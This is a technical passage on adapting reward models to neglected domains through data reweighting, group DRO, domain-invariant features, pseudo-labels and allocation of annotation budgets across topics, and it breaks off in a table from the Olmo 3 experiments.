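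*DynaCF* (2026) uses versions of the preferred response that differ in superficial features but not in meaning. At each training step, it gives less weight to comparisons where such a change shifts the score difference or reverses the ranking. Wang, Donoway and Murfet also describe DORM, a 2025 method that weights whole datasets. This is closer to weighting by domain, but it aims to limit the effect of noisy data rather than to match a target's mix of topics.

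The HelpSteer3-Preference experiments come closer to testing topic weights, because leaving out a domain is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Removing the code comparisons improved the model's accuracy on code, so giving them more weight could have lowered it.

To test reweighting convincingly, developers would train the same reward model on the same comparisons, with and without topic weights, and report its accuracy in each domain. They should also train a version on a subsample with the target's topic mix. Until they have such results, they should use target comparisons to test whether topic weights help.

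Reweighting can also make training noisier. Driss and colleagues used batches of 128 comparisons. A domain that makes up 4.2% of the data would contribute about five comparisons to each batch, and with the weights from the earlier example, those five would carry 30% of the total weight. One careless annotation among them could noticeably affect that training step.

### Weighting annotators

The same methods can correct for an unrepresentative group of annotators. Suppose 70% of group A and 20% of group B prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one. If two-thirds of the annotators belong to group A, the blunt answer gets 53% of the votes. If the target population is split evenly between the two groups, it should get only 45%.

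In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose copying annotations from underrepresented groups, a method called Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR). It multiplies post-stratification weights by a constant and rounds them to whole numbers. An annotation with a rounded weight of 2 appears twice in the training data.

In the PAIR example, each text has six annotations from group A and three from group B, while the population is evenly split. Dividing each group's population share by its annotation share gives weights of 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75 for A and 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5 for B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so PAIR copies each B annotation once. Each text then has 12 annotations, but Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of only eight, fewer than the original nine.

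Eckman, Ma and colleagues tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets with simulated annotators. They started with the share of real annotators who had called each tweet offensive, then made group A less likely to do so and group B more likely, by 5 to 30 percentage points. They trained the language model RoBERTa on a balanced set of annotations, two unbalanced sets, and an unbalanced set corrected with PAIR.

For offensive language, PAIR brought the model's predicted probabilities about as close to the real annotators' shares as training on balanced data did. Training on the unbalanced data without PAIR produced larger errors, which grew with the difference between the groups. But the F1 score, which measures yes-or-no decisions, hardly differed between the models. A reward model could have the same kind of problem without it showing in pairwise accuracy, which ignores the size of score differences.

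The results for hate speech were less clear. PAIR didn't improve the model on the full set of tweets, perhaps because only about 17% of the annotations were positive. It looked more promising on tweets the original annotators had disagreed on.

Fading should be less of a problem here because PAIR's training data contains conflicting labels for the same tweet. No network can fit them all, so the best prediction always depends on the weights. In a preference dataset with only one vote per pair, a large network could still memorise every vote with enough training.

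PAIR has not yet been shown to work for reward models. The simulation had only two groups, and group membership alone explained the difference in their labels. Real annotators differ in many ways, and the developer has to know which differences matter. In their earlier position paper, Eckman and colleagues explain that weights reduce bias only if they are based on the traits that affect both who takes part and how people label. They also warn that some crowd workers give false answers about themselves to protect their privacy.

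### What weighting assumes

All these methods assume that, within each cell, the comparisons in the dataset resemble the missing ones. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". For example, if the developer weights by topic, the health comparisons in the dataset have to be typical of all those in the target.

Filtering can break this assumption. Suppose a team collects 1,000 health comparisons for a test and discards 300 because the annotators disagreed too much. A reward model is right on 80% of the remaining comparisons but would have been right on only 60% of the discarded ones. Its true accuracy on health is 74%, but the filtered test gives 80%.

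Weighting then increases the error in the overall result. If health makes up 5% of the test, the 6-point error adds 0.3 points to overall accuracy. If the developer raises health's share to 20% to match the target, the same error adds 1.2 points.

Safety filters cause a similar problem in training. If a team removes every prompt about overdoses, the remaining questions about medicines are mostly routine. Giving them four times the weight makes the dataset's share of medical questions look right, but the reward model still learns nothing directly about how to answer someone who has taken too many pills.

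Using finer cells can make the assumption more plausible. A developer could separate routine questions about medicines from urgent ones, but would then find the urgent cell empty. Responses can be missing too. If every answer in a domain came from models that were popular in 2024, weighting the domain more heavily wouldn't show what people think of newer models' answers.

Developers can check part of the assumption by comparing the weighted dataset with the target on features they didn't use to set the weights. Sarig and colleagues recommend dividing the difference between the sample average and the target average by the target's standard deviation. Suppose prompts average 100 words in the dataset and 80 in the target, and the target's standard deviation is 50. The standardised difference is 0.4. If weighting by topic brings the dataset's average down to 84 words, the difference falls to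 0.08, which suggests that the weights also corrected most of the mismatch in length.

This check requires a sample of target prompts that nobody has filtered. It also can't detect a difference in preferences.

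## What other methods adapt a reward model to a neglected domain?

Topic weighting gives every comparison within a domain the same weight and uses no information about what people in the neglected domain prefer. Other methods use the model's errors, or samples from the neglected domain, to decide what to emphasize in training. They differ mainly in what they require from that domain: labeled comparisons, a record of which existing comparisons belong to it, or only unlabeled text.

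### Learning a weight for each comparison

In the STEM experiment mentioned earlier, Driss and colleagues gave each of the 155,577 Arena votes its own weight. All the weights start at 1, and the method then repeats four steps:

1. Train the reward model on the weighted comparisons for about a tenth of a normal run.
2. Measure its loss on a separate set of comparisons from the target domain.
3. Calculate how that loss would have changed if each training comparison had counted slightly more.
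4. Adjust every weight in the direction that lowers the target loss.

At the end of each run, the model goes back to its original state but the weights carry over to the next run. The adjustment in the last step is

new weight = max(0, old weight − η × ∂(target loss) / ∂(weight))

where η sets the size of the change. The derivative is called a metagradient because it passes back through the training steps themselves.

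With only one training step, the derivative is easy to write down:

∂(target loss) / ∂wᵢ = −(step size) × (gradient of target loss) · (gradient of comparison i's loss)

A comparison therefore gains weight if training on it moves the model in the same direction as training on the target comparisons would. In the earlier example with two features, suppose the preferred target answers are more correct by 1 and shorter by 1. If both feature weights start at zero, a source comparison won by the more correct answer gains weight, and one won by the longer answer loses weight. If the winner is both more correct and longer by the same amount, the two effects cancel. Driss and colleagues found that looking only one step ahead worked much worse than looking over a longer stretch of training.

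They used 6,796 STEM comparisons to set the weights and another 6,796 to test the result. The loss fell from 0.663 to 0.557, which means that the model's typical probability for the preferred response (the geometric mean) rose only from about 52% to 57%. In a separate comparison with the same data, learned weights reached a loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best method that simply discarded unhelpful votes.

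STEM is also not neglected in Arena's votes, since so many concern programming. The votes and the STEM labels differed more in their standard of judgement than in topic. Visitors cast the votes, while the labels came from annotators with relevant qualifications and from checks of mathematical correctness. The weights may have worked mainly by picking out votes that happened to follow the stricter standard. They could not have added a topic that was missing from the votes.

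### How few target comparisons are enough

A developer with some target comparisons could also add them to the training data instead of using them to set weights. Driss and colleagues started with 33,000 Arena votes and varying numbers of STEM comparisons, which they used for training, for setting weights, or for both. For every number of STEM comparisons they tried, test loss was lowest when they kept 250 for setting the weights and trained on the rest. The smallest number was about 1,700, so the experiment doesn't show what to do with only 300.

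A set of 250 comparisons is far too small to determine all the weights of a model with thousands of features, but it can help choose between different ways of using the source data. Driss and colleagues prove this for a simplified linear model in which about half the source labels contain a small error linked to an irrelevant feature. A model trained on all the source data learns the error, and fine-tuning on a few target examples can't fully remove it. Training only on the subset of source examples that gives the lowest target loss does remove it as the source dataset grows, even with only four target examples. The proof assumes an exhaustive search over every possible subset of the source data.

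### Extending the weights to new data

Separate weights are useless for comparisons that arrive later. Driss and colleagues therefore also learned a rule that calculates a weight from the text:

weight = log(1 + exp(a · φ + b))

Here φ is a list of 4,608 numbers that represents the prompt and the two responses, and the method learns a and b instead of the individual weights. A rule learned on 45,000 votes and 5,000 STEM comparisons also improved training on the full set of votes, most of which had not been used to learn the rule. Weights learned with a 0.5B model also lowered the loss of 1.5B, 3B and 7B models, so a developer can do the compute-heavy step of learning the weights on a small model.

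The method still takes substantial compute. With 77,000 votes, the 0.5B model needed about 58 GPU-hours to reach a loss that no method using less compute matched. The method can also overfit. When Driss and colleagues used 3,000 expert-level Arena comparisons as the target, the first few updates improved the test loss, but later ones made it worse.

Most of the tests used the 0.5B model, and nobody outside the team appears to have repeated them on another company's data. Four of the seven researchers are affiliated with Arena, which collected the votes, and the other three with Hiddenweights.

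### Training for the worst domain

If existing comparisons have domain labels, a developer can train for whichever domain the reward model handles worst. This is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the dataset, while group DRO minimises the largest average loss in any domain:

minimise over r: max over d of L_d(r)

L_d(r) is reward model r's average loss in domain d. The developer doesn't need to know the target's mix of topics, because the average loss on any mix of the same domains can't be higher than the loss in the worst domain.

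Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied this idea to preference learning. They rewrite the objective with a weight α_d for each group, where the weights add up to 1:

minimise over r: max over α of Σ α_d × L_d(r)

Each training step multiplies each domain's weight by exp(η × L_d), rescales the weights to add up to 1, and then updates the model on the weighted loss. Suppose medicine and coding both start with a weight of 0.5, η is 0.1, and the losses stay at 0.6 for medicine and 0.3 for coding. Medicine has 57% of the weight after 10 steps and 95% after 100. Normally the extra weight would reduce the loss in medicine, and the weights would stop shifting once the two losses were equal.

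Ramesh and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) and a related method, so their results are for language models rather than separate reward models. In simulations with two groups, their approach lowered the worst group's loss more than weighting by group size did. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, weighting by size had no effect, while group DRO still helped.

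Ramesh and colleagues also trained a 2B model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Group DRO lowered the highest loss of any country and raised accuracy for the country where the model had been least accurate. They suggest using topics such as physics and chemistry as groups, but tested only countries and artificial groups. They acknowledge that their method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult.

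Later evidence is less encouraging. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) sorted prompts and responses into six clusters and changed the mix of clusters between training and testing. Group weights alone, which amount to the method of Ramesh and colleagues, raised accuracy on the worst cluster from 76.2% to 76.8% with a 0.5B model and left it at 83.4% with a 1B model.

Jian and Yang's full method raised the 0.5B model's accuracy on the worst cluster to 81.7%. It makes small harmful changes to the numbers that represent each prompt, so that the model learns to cope with unfamiliar prompts. It also adds a penalty for large score differences:

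loss = −log σ(m) + ρ × max(m, 0)

where m is the preferred response's lead and ρ is the share of labels that might be wrong. With ρ at 0.05, the loss is lowest when m is about 2.9, so the model has no reason to become more confident than that. Changing the prompts without group weights already gave 80.4%, which suggests that group weights contributed little of the improvement.

### Why noisy domains attract weight

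Group DRO assumes that a high loss means the model has more to learn, but the loss can also be high because people disagree. If 60% of people prefer one poem and 40% the other, even a perfect reward model has an average loss of

−0.6 × log 0.6 − 0.4 × log 0.4 = 0.67

If people split 95 to 5 on answers to medical questions, the lowest possible loss is 0.20. Suppose the reward model already has the lowest possible loss on poetry but has a loss of 0.45 on medicine because it has seen few medical comparisons. Group DRO shifts weight from medicine to poetry because poetry's loss is higher, even though the model can only improve on medicine.

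This follows from the formula, but experiments would be needed to show how much damage it does in practice. Collecting more poetry comparisons wouldn't solve it. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that noise in human preferences persists however much data a developer collects. Ramesh and colleagues recognise that their objective may be too cautious and lower average performance, so they also describe a compromise between the worst-group loss and the average loss.

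Guarding against more kinds of change can make training even more cautious. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) warns that methods designed for any shift in prompts, responses and labels together may account for cases that would never occur and improve more slowly on the data the model actually sees.

### Measuring what is left to learn

AutoMixAlign avoids the poetry problem by comparing the model with a specialist for each domain. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, first train one specialist per dataset with DPO. They then train a general model to minimise

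max over d of the average, over comparisons z in domain d, of max(L(θ, z) − L(θ_d, z), 0)

where θ is the general model and θ_d is the specialist. The difference between the two losses is called the excess loss. In the example, a poetry specialist would also have a loss of about 0.67, so poetry would have almost no excess loss. Medicine could have an excess of up to 0.25 and would get most of the weight.

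The zero in the formula "clips" the excess loss, so a comparison stops affecting training once the general model matches the specialist on it. Corrado and colleagues' method can increase a domain's influence by giving its loss more weight or by drawing more examples from it.

They tested both versions on a 7B model with datasets for helpfulness, coding and harmlessness, and averaged the scores from five benchmarks:

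| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 39.2 |
| All data combined | 51.0 |
| Equal sampling from each dataset | 45.0 |
| Equal sampling with clipped excess loss | 52.1 |
| Adaptive sampling without clipping | 51.4 |
| Adaptive sampling with clipping | 53.2 |
| Adaptive weights with clipping | 54.4 |

Most of the improvement over equal sampling came from clipping, which added 7.1 points with the mix unchanged. Adapting the mix added another 1.1. With equal sampling and no clipping, the score on one coding test fell from 49.9% before training to 27.7%. Corrado and colleagues found that, without clipping, the adaptive version overfitted the coding data. A developer may therefore gain more from stopping training on a domain at the right time than from finding its ideal share of the mix.

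Sampling has an advantage when there are many small domains. In another test, Corrado and colleagues treated ten copies of a 250-example coding set as separate tasks and added one set of 10,000 safety examples. The weighting version drew equally from all 11 tasks, so one pass included only about 1,136 safety examples. At most 90% of its answers were non-toxic, compared with almost 100% for the sampling version.

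AutoMixAlign takes about twice as many training steps as ordinary DPO because it also trains specialist models. It may also struggle with neglected domains. A specialist trained for three passes on 50 comparisons could memorise them, including any careless choices. Its loss would then be close to zero, and the general model's higher loss would look like room for improvement even if the general model had only failed to memorise noise.

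Both AutoMixAlign and group DRO need comparisons from the neglected domain, because they have to calculate a loss there.

### Matching unlabeled text from the target

DIAL, the method in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, needs no preferences from the target, but it does need responses as well as prompts. It adds a second output, the critic, to the reward model. The critic learns to tell source texts from target texts by their internal features. Meanwhile, training changes those features to make the two kinds of text harder to tell apart. The reward model minimises

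source preference loss + distance between source and target features

The distance is the smallest average amount that source features would have to move to match the target features. If a single feature has the values 1, 2 and 3 in the source and 4, 5 and 6 in the target, the distance is 3. The ANCHOR method instead keeps features close to a frozen copy, which doesn't use target text.

The idea is that if good English and good Korean answers produce similar features, a score learned from English comparisons will also work in Korean. The tests compared DIAL with a reward model trained only on source comparisons and with one trained on labeled target comparisons:

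| Change from source to target | Source only | DIAL | Labeled target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | about 66% |
| Formal text to noisy internet posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | about 73% |
| 10 safety comparisons to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Parts of essays to whole essays (rank correlation) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

On translated posts, DIAL did as well as training on target labels, and training on labels from both domains did slightly better. On essays, DIAL closed only about 14% of the gap. A simpler method, which also trained the model to write the preferred source responses, did about as well as DIAL on essays, with a correlation of 0.56.

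The translated and noisy texts contain much the same questions and answers as the source, so these tests mostly measure adaptation to a change of form. Moving from cookery to tax law changes the content, and moving from parts of essays to whole essays partly does too. DIAL's bound on the target error also assumes that the same true reward applies in both domains.

Matching the features could do harm if preferences differ between domains. In the earlier example with conflicting length preferences, the reward model needed a feature that showed which domain a pair came from. DIAL is designed to remove that kind of information. If it removed all of it, the model could not learn to favour both long stories and short medical answers.

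The model can also match features wrongly. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* gives the example of picking the odd one out. If the source has one vegetable among fruits and the target has one fruit among vegetables, the model could match fruit with vegetables and learn to choose "not fruit". More varied target data should make this less likely. Training the critic against the rest of the model can also be unstable.

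DIAL may help when the responses change rather than the topic. In one experiment, it adapted the reward model to the language model's latest answers after each round of reinforcement learning. The language model improved faster and did better on a separate test, without anyone judging the new answers. The test covered only whether the model should comply with a potentially harmful request, which is much simpler to judge than which of two stories is better.

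### Fine-tuning and pseudo-labels

A developer can also adapt the language model rather than the reward model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared ways to adapt a language model from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from cybercrime prompts to prompts about violence and physical harm.

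One approach was to fine-tune on answers from the target domain before training on preferences from the source domain. Another used pseudo-labels, which are preference labels not given by a person. A larger "teacher" model wrote a new answer to each target prompt, and Karouzos and colleagues marked it as preferred over the dataset's original answer without checking whether it was better.

These are the results for an 8B Llama model that they trained with DPO to write summaries. The win rate is the share of news summaries that GPT-5-nano preferred to the reference summary:

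| Fine-tuning data | Preference data | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit | 58.1% |
| News | Reddit | 56.8% |
| Reddit and news | Reddit | 68.5% |
| Teacher's Reddit summaries | Pseudo-labels for Reddit | 62.9% |
| Teacher's news summaries | Pseudo-labels for news | 78.5% |

The last two rows separate the effect of the teacher from that of the topic. Using the teacher on Reddit posts added 4.8 points to the original result, and using it on news instead added another 15.6. Training on a tenth of the pseudo-labeled news data gave a win rate of 77.1%, almost as good as training on all of it. Fine-tuning on the teacher's news summaries without preference training did even better, at 83.4%.

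Pseudo-labels also helped on the other two pairs. With the same model and training method, they raised the win rate on cooking questions from 61.5% to 75.5%. Models trained only on engineering questions tended to answer cooking questions like engineers. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalise this, the win rate fell to 57.6% without pseudo-labels and rose to 79.0% with them. A general-purpose judge can therefore miss differences between domains.

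On prompts about violence, every pseudo-labeling method except PPO, a reinforcement learning method, made more than 95% of the Llama model's answers safe, compared with 33% before training. With OLMo-3-7B, adding DPO to the pseudo-labeled fine-tuning lowered the share of safe answers from 95.6% to 63.1%.

### What pseudo-labels do to variety

The improvement came with a large loss of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues had each model summarise the same article 16 times and measured how much the summaries varied in meaning, on a scale where 0 means no variation. The model with ordinary fine-tuning on Reddit scored 0.46, and the one trained with DPO on Reddit preferences scored 0.24. Models trained on pseudo-labels with DPO or similar methods scored 0.07 to 0.08. Those trained on pseudo-labels with reinforcement learning kept more variety, scoring 0.22 to 0.25.

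Summaries of unrelated articles also became more alike. About 10% followed a template that began "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of summaries from models trained on Reddit. The teacher used the template 10.5% of the time. Less variation may be acceptable in news summaries, which should stick to the facts, but it would be a serious flaw in fiction.

These results concern language models, so they show only indirectly how a reward model would behave. Karouzos and colleagues did train reward models for their reinforcement learning runs. On prompts about violence, 95.6% of the Llama model's answers were safe after a run with a pseudo-labeled reward model, compared with 39.5% after a run with a reward model trained on cybercrime. But the run with the pseudo-labeled reward model also started from a language model fine-tuned on the teacher's answers. For OLMo, that fine-tuning alone produced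 95.6% safe answers, so the pseudo-labeled reward model may have added little.

These pseudo-labels could also teach a reward model a shortcut. The teacher always wrote the preferred answer, so the reward model could get every training pair right by recognising the teacher's style. Reward models trained on PRISM similarly learned to recognise popular language models.

Asking an AI judge to compare two existing answers avoids this, because the same language model can win some pairs and lose others. Driss and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash relabel Arena votes, and it agreed with the human voters 68% of the time. Adding 110,000 of these labels to 45,000 human votes didn't improve on the human votes alone when every comparison counted equally. With learned weights, the combination did better than either source alone. The weighted method still used 3,000 human comparisons from the target, so the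 AI labels reduced the need for human judgement without removing it.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Needs from the target | Assumes | Gain | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights, Driss and colleagues | Hundreds or thousands of comparisons | The source already contains useful comparisons | STEM loss fell from 0.663 to 0.557 | Overfitted a target set of 3,000 |
| Group DRO, Ramesh and colleagues | Some comparisons, with domain labels | A high loss means there is more to learn | Lower loss for the worst of five countries | Barely helped the worst cluster in a later test |
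| AutoMixAlign, Corrado and colleagues | Enough comparisons to train a specialist | The specialist's loss is a good goal | Average score rose from 51.0 to 54.4 | Doubles the training steps |
| DIAL | Unlabeled prompts and responses | Preferences are the same in both domains | Accuracy on translations rose from 62.1% to 66.1% | Closed little of the gap on essays |
| Fine-tuning on target answers, Karouzos and colleagues | Prompts with good answers | Source preferences suit the target | Win rate rose from 58.1% to 68.5% with mixed data | Fell to 56.8% with target data alone |
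| Pseudo-labels, Karouzos and colleagues | Prompts, existing answers and a stronger model | The stronger model's answers are better | Win rate rose from 58.1% to 78.5% | Removed most of the variety |

The gains are measured on different scales, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Only learned weights and DIAL have direct results for separate reward models, and no experiment in the table compares all six methods on the same neglected topic.

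### When to collect new comparisons instead

A developer needs labeled comparisons from the target domain even for a method that trains without them, because there is no other way to check that it worked. With 300 test comparisons and an accuracy of about 75%, the margin of error is about five points, which is larger than DIAL's four-point gain on translated posts. Testing the old and new reward models on the same comparisons makes the difference between them easier to detect, but a much smaller test would still be of little use.

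The developer has to find annotators for the test anyway, so asking them for a few hundred more comparisons is often the simpler remedy. This makes most sense when only one or two domains are neglected and suitable annotators are available. It is also better when preferences in the domain may differ from those in the source, because unlabeled text can't reveal such a difference and a stronger model may not capture it.

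A small number of comparisons can have a large effect when they show a clear preference. In the DIAL experiments, ten safety comparisons were enough for 84.5% accuracy before the method used any unlabeled data. In the experiment on harmful advice, 1,000 medical pairs changed a reward model's choices in many other areas. A few hundred comparisons will achieve less if the domain contains many different tasks or its annotators often disagree.

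The other methods become more attractive as the number of neglected domains grows. Collecting 300 comparisons in each of 50 domains, with three annotators per comparison, would take 45,000 ratings. Learned weights could be a good choice if the existing data covers those domains but mixes careful judgements with careless ones. DIAL is better suited to a language with plenty of text and few annotators.

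New comparisons also need enough influence in training. If a developer adds 300 comparisons to the 40,476 in HelpSteer3-Preference, the new ones make up only 0.7% of the data. To raise their share to 10%, the developer would have to count each one about 15 times, which would magnify any mistakes in them.

Training on the new comparisons last could also give them influence, but it could damage what the model has already learned. Karouzos and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned a model on Reddit summaries and then on news summaries. Its win rate on news was 35.2%, compared with 56.4% when they trained in the opposite order. This result may not carry over to reward models, so a developer should compare training on the new comparisons last with mixing them into the old ones, using held-out target comparisons.

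## How should topics be chosen for new comparisons?

A team with money for new comparisons has to divide it between topics. Survey statistics has good rules for this, but each one requires a target population. The team has to define that population by judging which people and which questions the reward model should serve, because no formula can determine this.

### Choosing the target

One option is to match each topic's share of comparisons to its share of the prompts people send, which can be estimated from statistics on chatbot use. This minimises the errors that users meet on average. But people tend to ask about what chatbots already do well. Someone who gets a poor answer about a pension may not ask again, and the falling share of pension questions would then seem to justify collecting even fewer comparisons on the topic. Current use also changes quickly, as the sharp fall in writing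 requests to ChatGPT shows.

Another option is to aim for equal accuracy in every domain, so that someone who asks only about tenancy law can rely on the scores as much as a programmer can. This means spending less on common topics, so most users get a slightly worse model. The result also depends on how the team defines a domain. If it treats ten programming languages as separate domains, it has to meet the accuracy target in each of them instead of once for programming as a whole. Equal accuracy is also impossible where people disagree too much. If readers split 60 to 40 over which poem is better, a team could not reach 80% accuracy however many comparisons it bought. It can avoid this problem by aiming to bring every domain equally close to its best achievable accuracy.

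A team can also give extra weight to domains where mistakes do serious harm. Bad advice about an overdose can kill someone, whereas a bad film recommendation only wastes an evening. To set the weights, the team has to judge how much worse one mistake is than the other. Qualified annotators are also expensive. If a medical comparison costs $45 and one about everyday advice costs $5, each medical comparison uses money that could have bought nine everyday ones.

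Jung and colleagues argue that the mix of prompts in a dataset shapes which language model counts as "best", and that choosing the mix is a value judgement. They built a tool that lets people pick topics from the LMArena votes, weight them and see how the rankings change. They tried it with ten practitioners. This works well for a leaderboard, because every reader can reweight the same votes. But the users of a finished chatbot can't reweight the comparisons behind its reward model, so the developer has to choose the mix for them.

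### Dividing a test budget

Stratified sampling fixes the number of comparisons in each domain in advance, as the HelpSteer3-Preference team did with its prompts. The best-known rule for setting those numbers is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains that the rule makes each domain's sample proportional to the domain's size multiplied by the standard deviation of the results within it. This gives the most precise estimate of the overall average for a fixed number of comparisons.

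For a reward model's accuracy p, the spread is √(p × (1 − p)). It is 0.4 at 80% accuracy and 0.5 at 50%.

The rule needs one change when some comparisons cost more than others. A domain with share W, spread S and n comparisons adds W²S²/n to the variance of the overall estimate. One more comparison reduces this by about W²S²/n², at a cost of c. The budget is well spent when an extra dollar achieves the same reduction in every domain, which happens when

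n is proportional to W × S / √c

Here is the rule applied to three domains with invented figures:

| Domain | Share of target | Spread | Cost | W × S / √c | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday advice | 70% | 0.4 | $5 | 0.125 | 81% |
| Programming | 20% | 0.5 | $20 | 0.022 | 14% |
| Medicine | 10% | 0.5 | $45 | 0.007 | 5% |

Medicine gets only half its share of the target because its comparisons are so expensive. If the team wants equal precision in every domain instead, the sample sizes should be proportional to the squared spread, whatever the shares and costs. That gives 24%, 38% and 38%. With $10,000 to spend, the margins of error are as follows:

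| Rule | Comparisons (everyday, programming, medicine) | Overall margin | Everyday margin | Medicine margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the target's shares | 583, 167, 83 | ±2.9 points | ±3.2 | ±10.7 |
| Neyman allocation with costs | 889, 159, 53 | ±2.8 points | ±2.6 | ±13.5 |
| Equal precision | 94, 147, 147 | ±5.9 points | ±8.1 | ±8.1 |

Neyman allocation barely improves on matching the topic shares, and it tells the team almost nothing about how well the reward model judges medicine. Aiming for equal precision in every topic solves that problem but doubles the overall margin of error.

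The gains are also modest on real data. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) predicted the spread in each group of items from automatic scores and used it to set the quotas for human labels. Compared with proportional quotas, this lowered the mean squared error on HelpSteer3 by 3% in one configuration and 7% in another. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) grouped test questions by a smaller model's uncertainty rather than by topic. Compared with drawing questions at random, proportional allocation reduced the mean squared error by 9% and approximate Neyman allocation by 16%. Grouping by topic would probably give smaller gains, because even a rise in accuracy from 60% to 90% only lowers the spread from 0.49 to 0.30.

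The team doesn't know the spreads before it starts, so *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes estimating them from a small first sample and then dividing the rest of the budget according to Neyman's rule.

Neyman allocation is designed for estimating an average, but a team may instead want to collect labels one at a time until it can decide whether to adopt an updated language model. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) shows that the rule can then neglect the prompts that most limit how quickly the evidence builds up.

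### Dividing a training budget

Most new comparisons go into training, where the aim is to reduce the reward model's errors rather than to measure them. The useful quantity is then how quickly errors fall as the comparisons in a domain accumulate. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, studied this for classifiers of photographs, book reviews and other data, though not for preferences. They modelled the error in group g as

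error = σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

where n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the size of the whole dataset. The σ term is what only the group's own data can reduce, the τ term is what any data can reduce, and δ is what no data can reduce. The exponents p and q say how fast the errors fall.

If p and q are the same for every group, the mix with the lowest average error gives each group a share proportional to

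(share of target × σ²)^(1 / (p + 1))

When the groups are equally hard to learn, small groups should therefore get a larger share of the training data than they have in the target. With p = 0.5, groups that make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the target should get 59%, 25% and 16% of the training data. This is because the first hundred comparisons about medicine reduce errors much more than another hundred about everyday advice, when there are already thousands of those.

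Costs push the other way. If the team ignores the τ term, it can include them by dividing each domain's share of the target by its cost inside the bracket. The following table does this for a budget of $100,000, with p = 0.5 and the same σ in every domain, and compares the three targets:

| Target | Everyday advice | Programming | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current use | 8,860 | 1,530 | 560 |
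| Equal accuracy | 1,430 | 1,430 | 1,430 |
| Current use, with medical errors counted ten times | 4,620 | 800 | 1,360 |

Choosing topics for equal accuracy across domains rather than by current use reduces the σ term for medicine by 37% but makes the one for everyday advice 2.5 times as large. Counting each medical error ten times reduces the medical term by almost as much (36%) and raises the σ term in the other two domains by only 38%. With these figures, giving medicine more weight suits a team worried about medicine better than requiring equal accuracy everywhere.

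Real conflicts between targets may be milder. Rolf and colleagues found that average error hardly changed over a wide middle range of mixes, even when errors in individual groups changed considerably. On two image datasets, average error rose sharply only when one group made up less than about 10% or 20% of the training data, or when the other group became too scarce. A team can therefore often favour a small domain without raising average error much. Reweighting the data and training for the worst group helped most when a group was very scarce, and less once the mix was good. Collecting a good mix in the first place also avoids the loss of precision that unequal weights cause.

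The estimated exponent p was around 0.5 for one image dataset but below 0.1 for book reviews, where the total amount of data mattered more than the genre. If preference data resemble the reviews, extra comparisons in a domain will help that domain less than the table suggests.

### When a comparison helps several domains

The formula treats data from all other groups as equally useful, so when every comparison costs the same, the τ term doesn't affect the best mix. Preference data vary more in usefulness. In the HelpSteer3-Preference experiments, a reward model was better at judging code after training on STEM comparisons than after training on code comparisons, and leaving code out of the full dataset also helped. So comparisons from one domain can help another domain more than its own comparisons do, or they can do harm.

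A transfer matrix records these effects. Each row below shows how many comparisons from each domain one comparison on the row's topic is worth. The figures are again invented, and they assume that careful medical judgements also teach the reward model about accuracy in other domains.

| One comparison about | Worth in everyday advice | Worth in programming | Worth in medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday advice | 1 | 0 | 0 |
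| Programming | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Medicine | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

A medical comparison now replaces two everyday comparisons and half a programming one, each worth $10 in total, so its effective price is $25 rather than $45. For a target that matches current use, the best purchase changes from 8,860 everyday, 1,530 programming and 560 medical comparisons to 7,540 everyday, 1,160 programming and 870 medical, which raises medicine's share from 5% to 9%. Counting transfer, the new purchase gives everyday advice 7% less useful data than the old one and programming 12% less, but medicine 55% more. The σ term of the average error falls by about 2%.

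Setting a minimum number of comparisons for each domain protects against relying too heavily on transfer. If an everyday comparison were worth 0.2 of a medical one, five of them would provide the same benefit for $25 instead of $45, and the calculation would lead to buying no medical comparisons. That would be reckless, because the matrix counts the ten-thousandth everyday comparison as being as useful for medicine as the first, which is unlikely, and everyday comparisons can't reveal preferences that exist only in medicine.

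Entries can also be negative. If each programming comparison strengthened a bias towards long answers and so undid the benefit of one everyday comparison, the effective price of a programming comparison would rise from $20 to $25.

The main obstacle is measuring the transfer matrix. With ten domains, it has 100 entries, and each entry requires a training run and enough test comparisons to detect a small change. Most teams could measure transfer only between a few broad groups of domains.

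### What happened when developers changed the mix

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports one of the most detailed tests of topic mixing. The team trained a language model directly on comparisons with DPO, so the results concern the language model's skills rather than a reward model's accuracy. They started with 100,000 prompts drawn almost uniformly from their pool, with WildChat limited to 35%. They then removed one domain at a time, or combined 50,000 examples from the original mix with 50,000 from a single domain.

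| Mix | Average of nine benchmarks | Mathematics (MATH) | Coding (CHE) | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-uniform | 54.3 | 67.3 | 68.5 | 79.3 |
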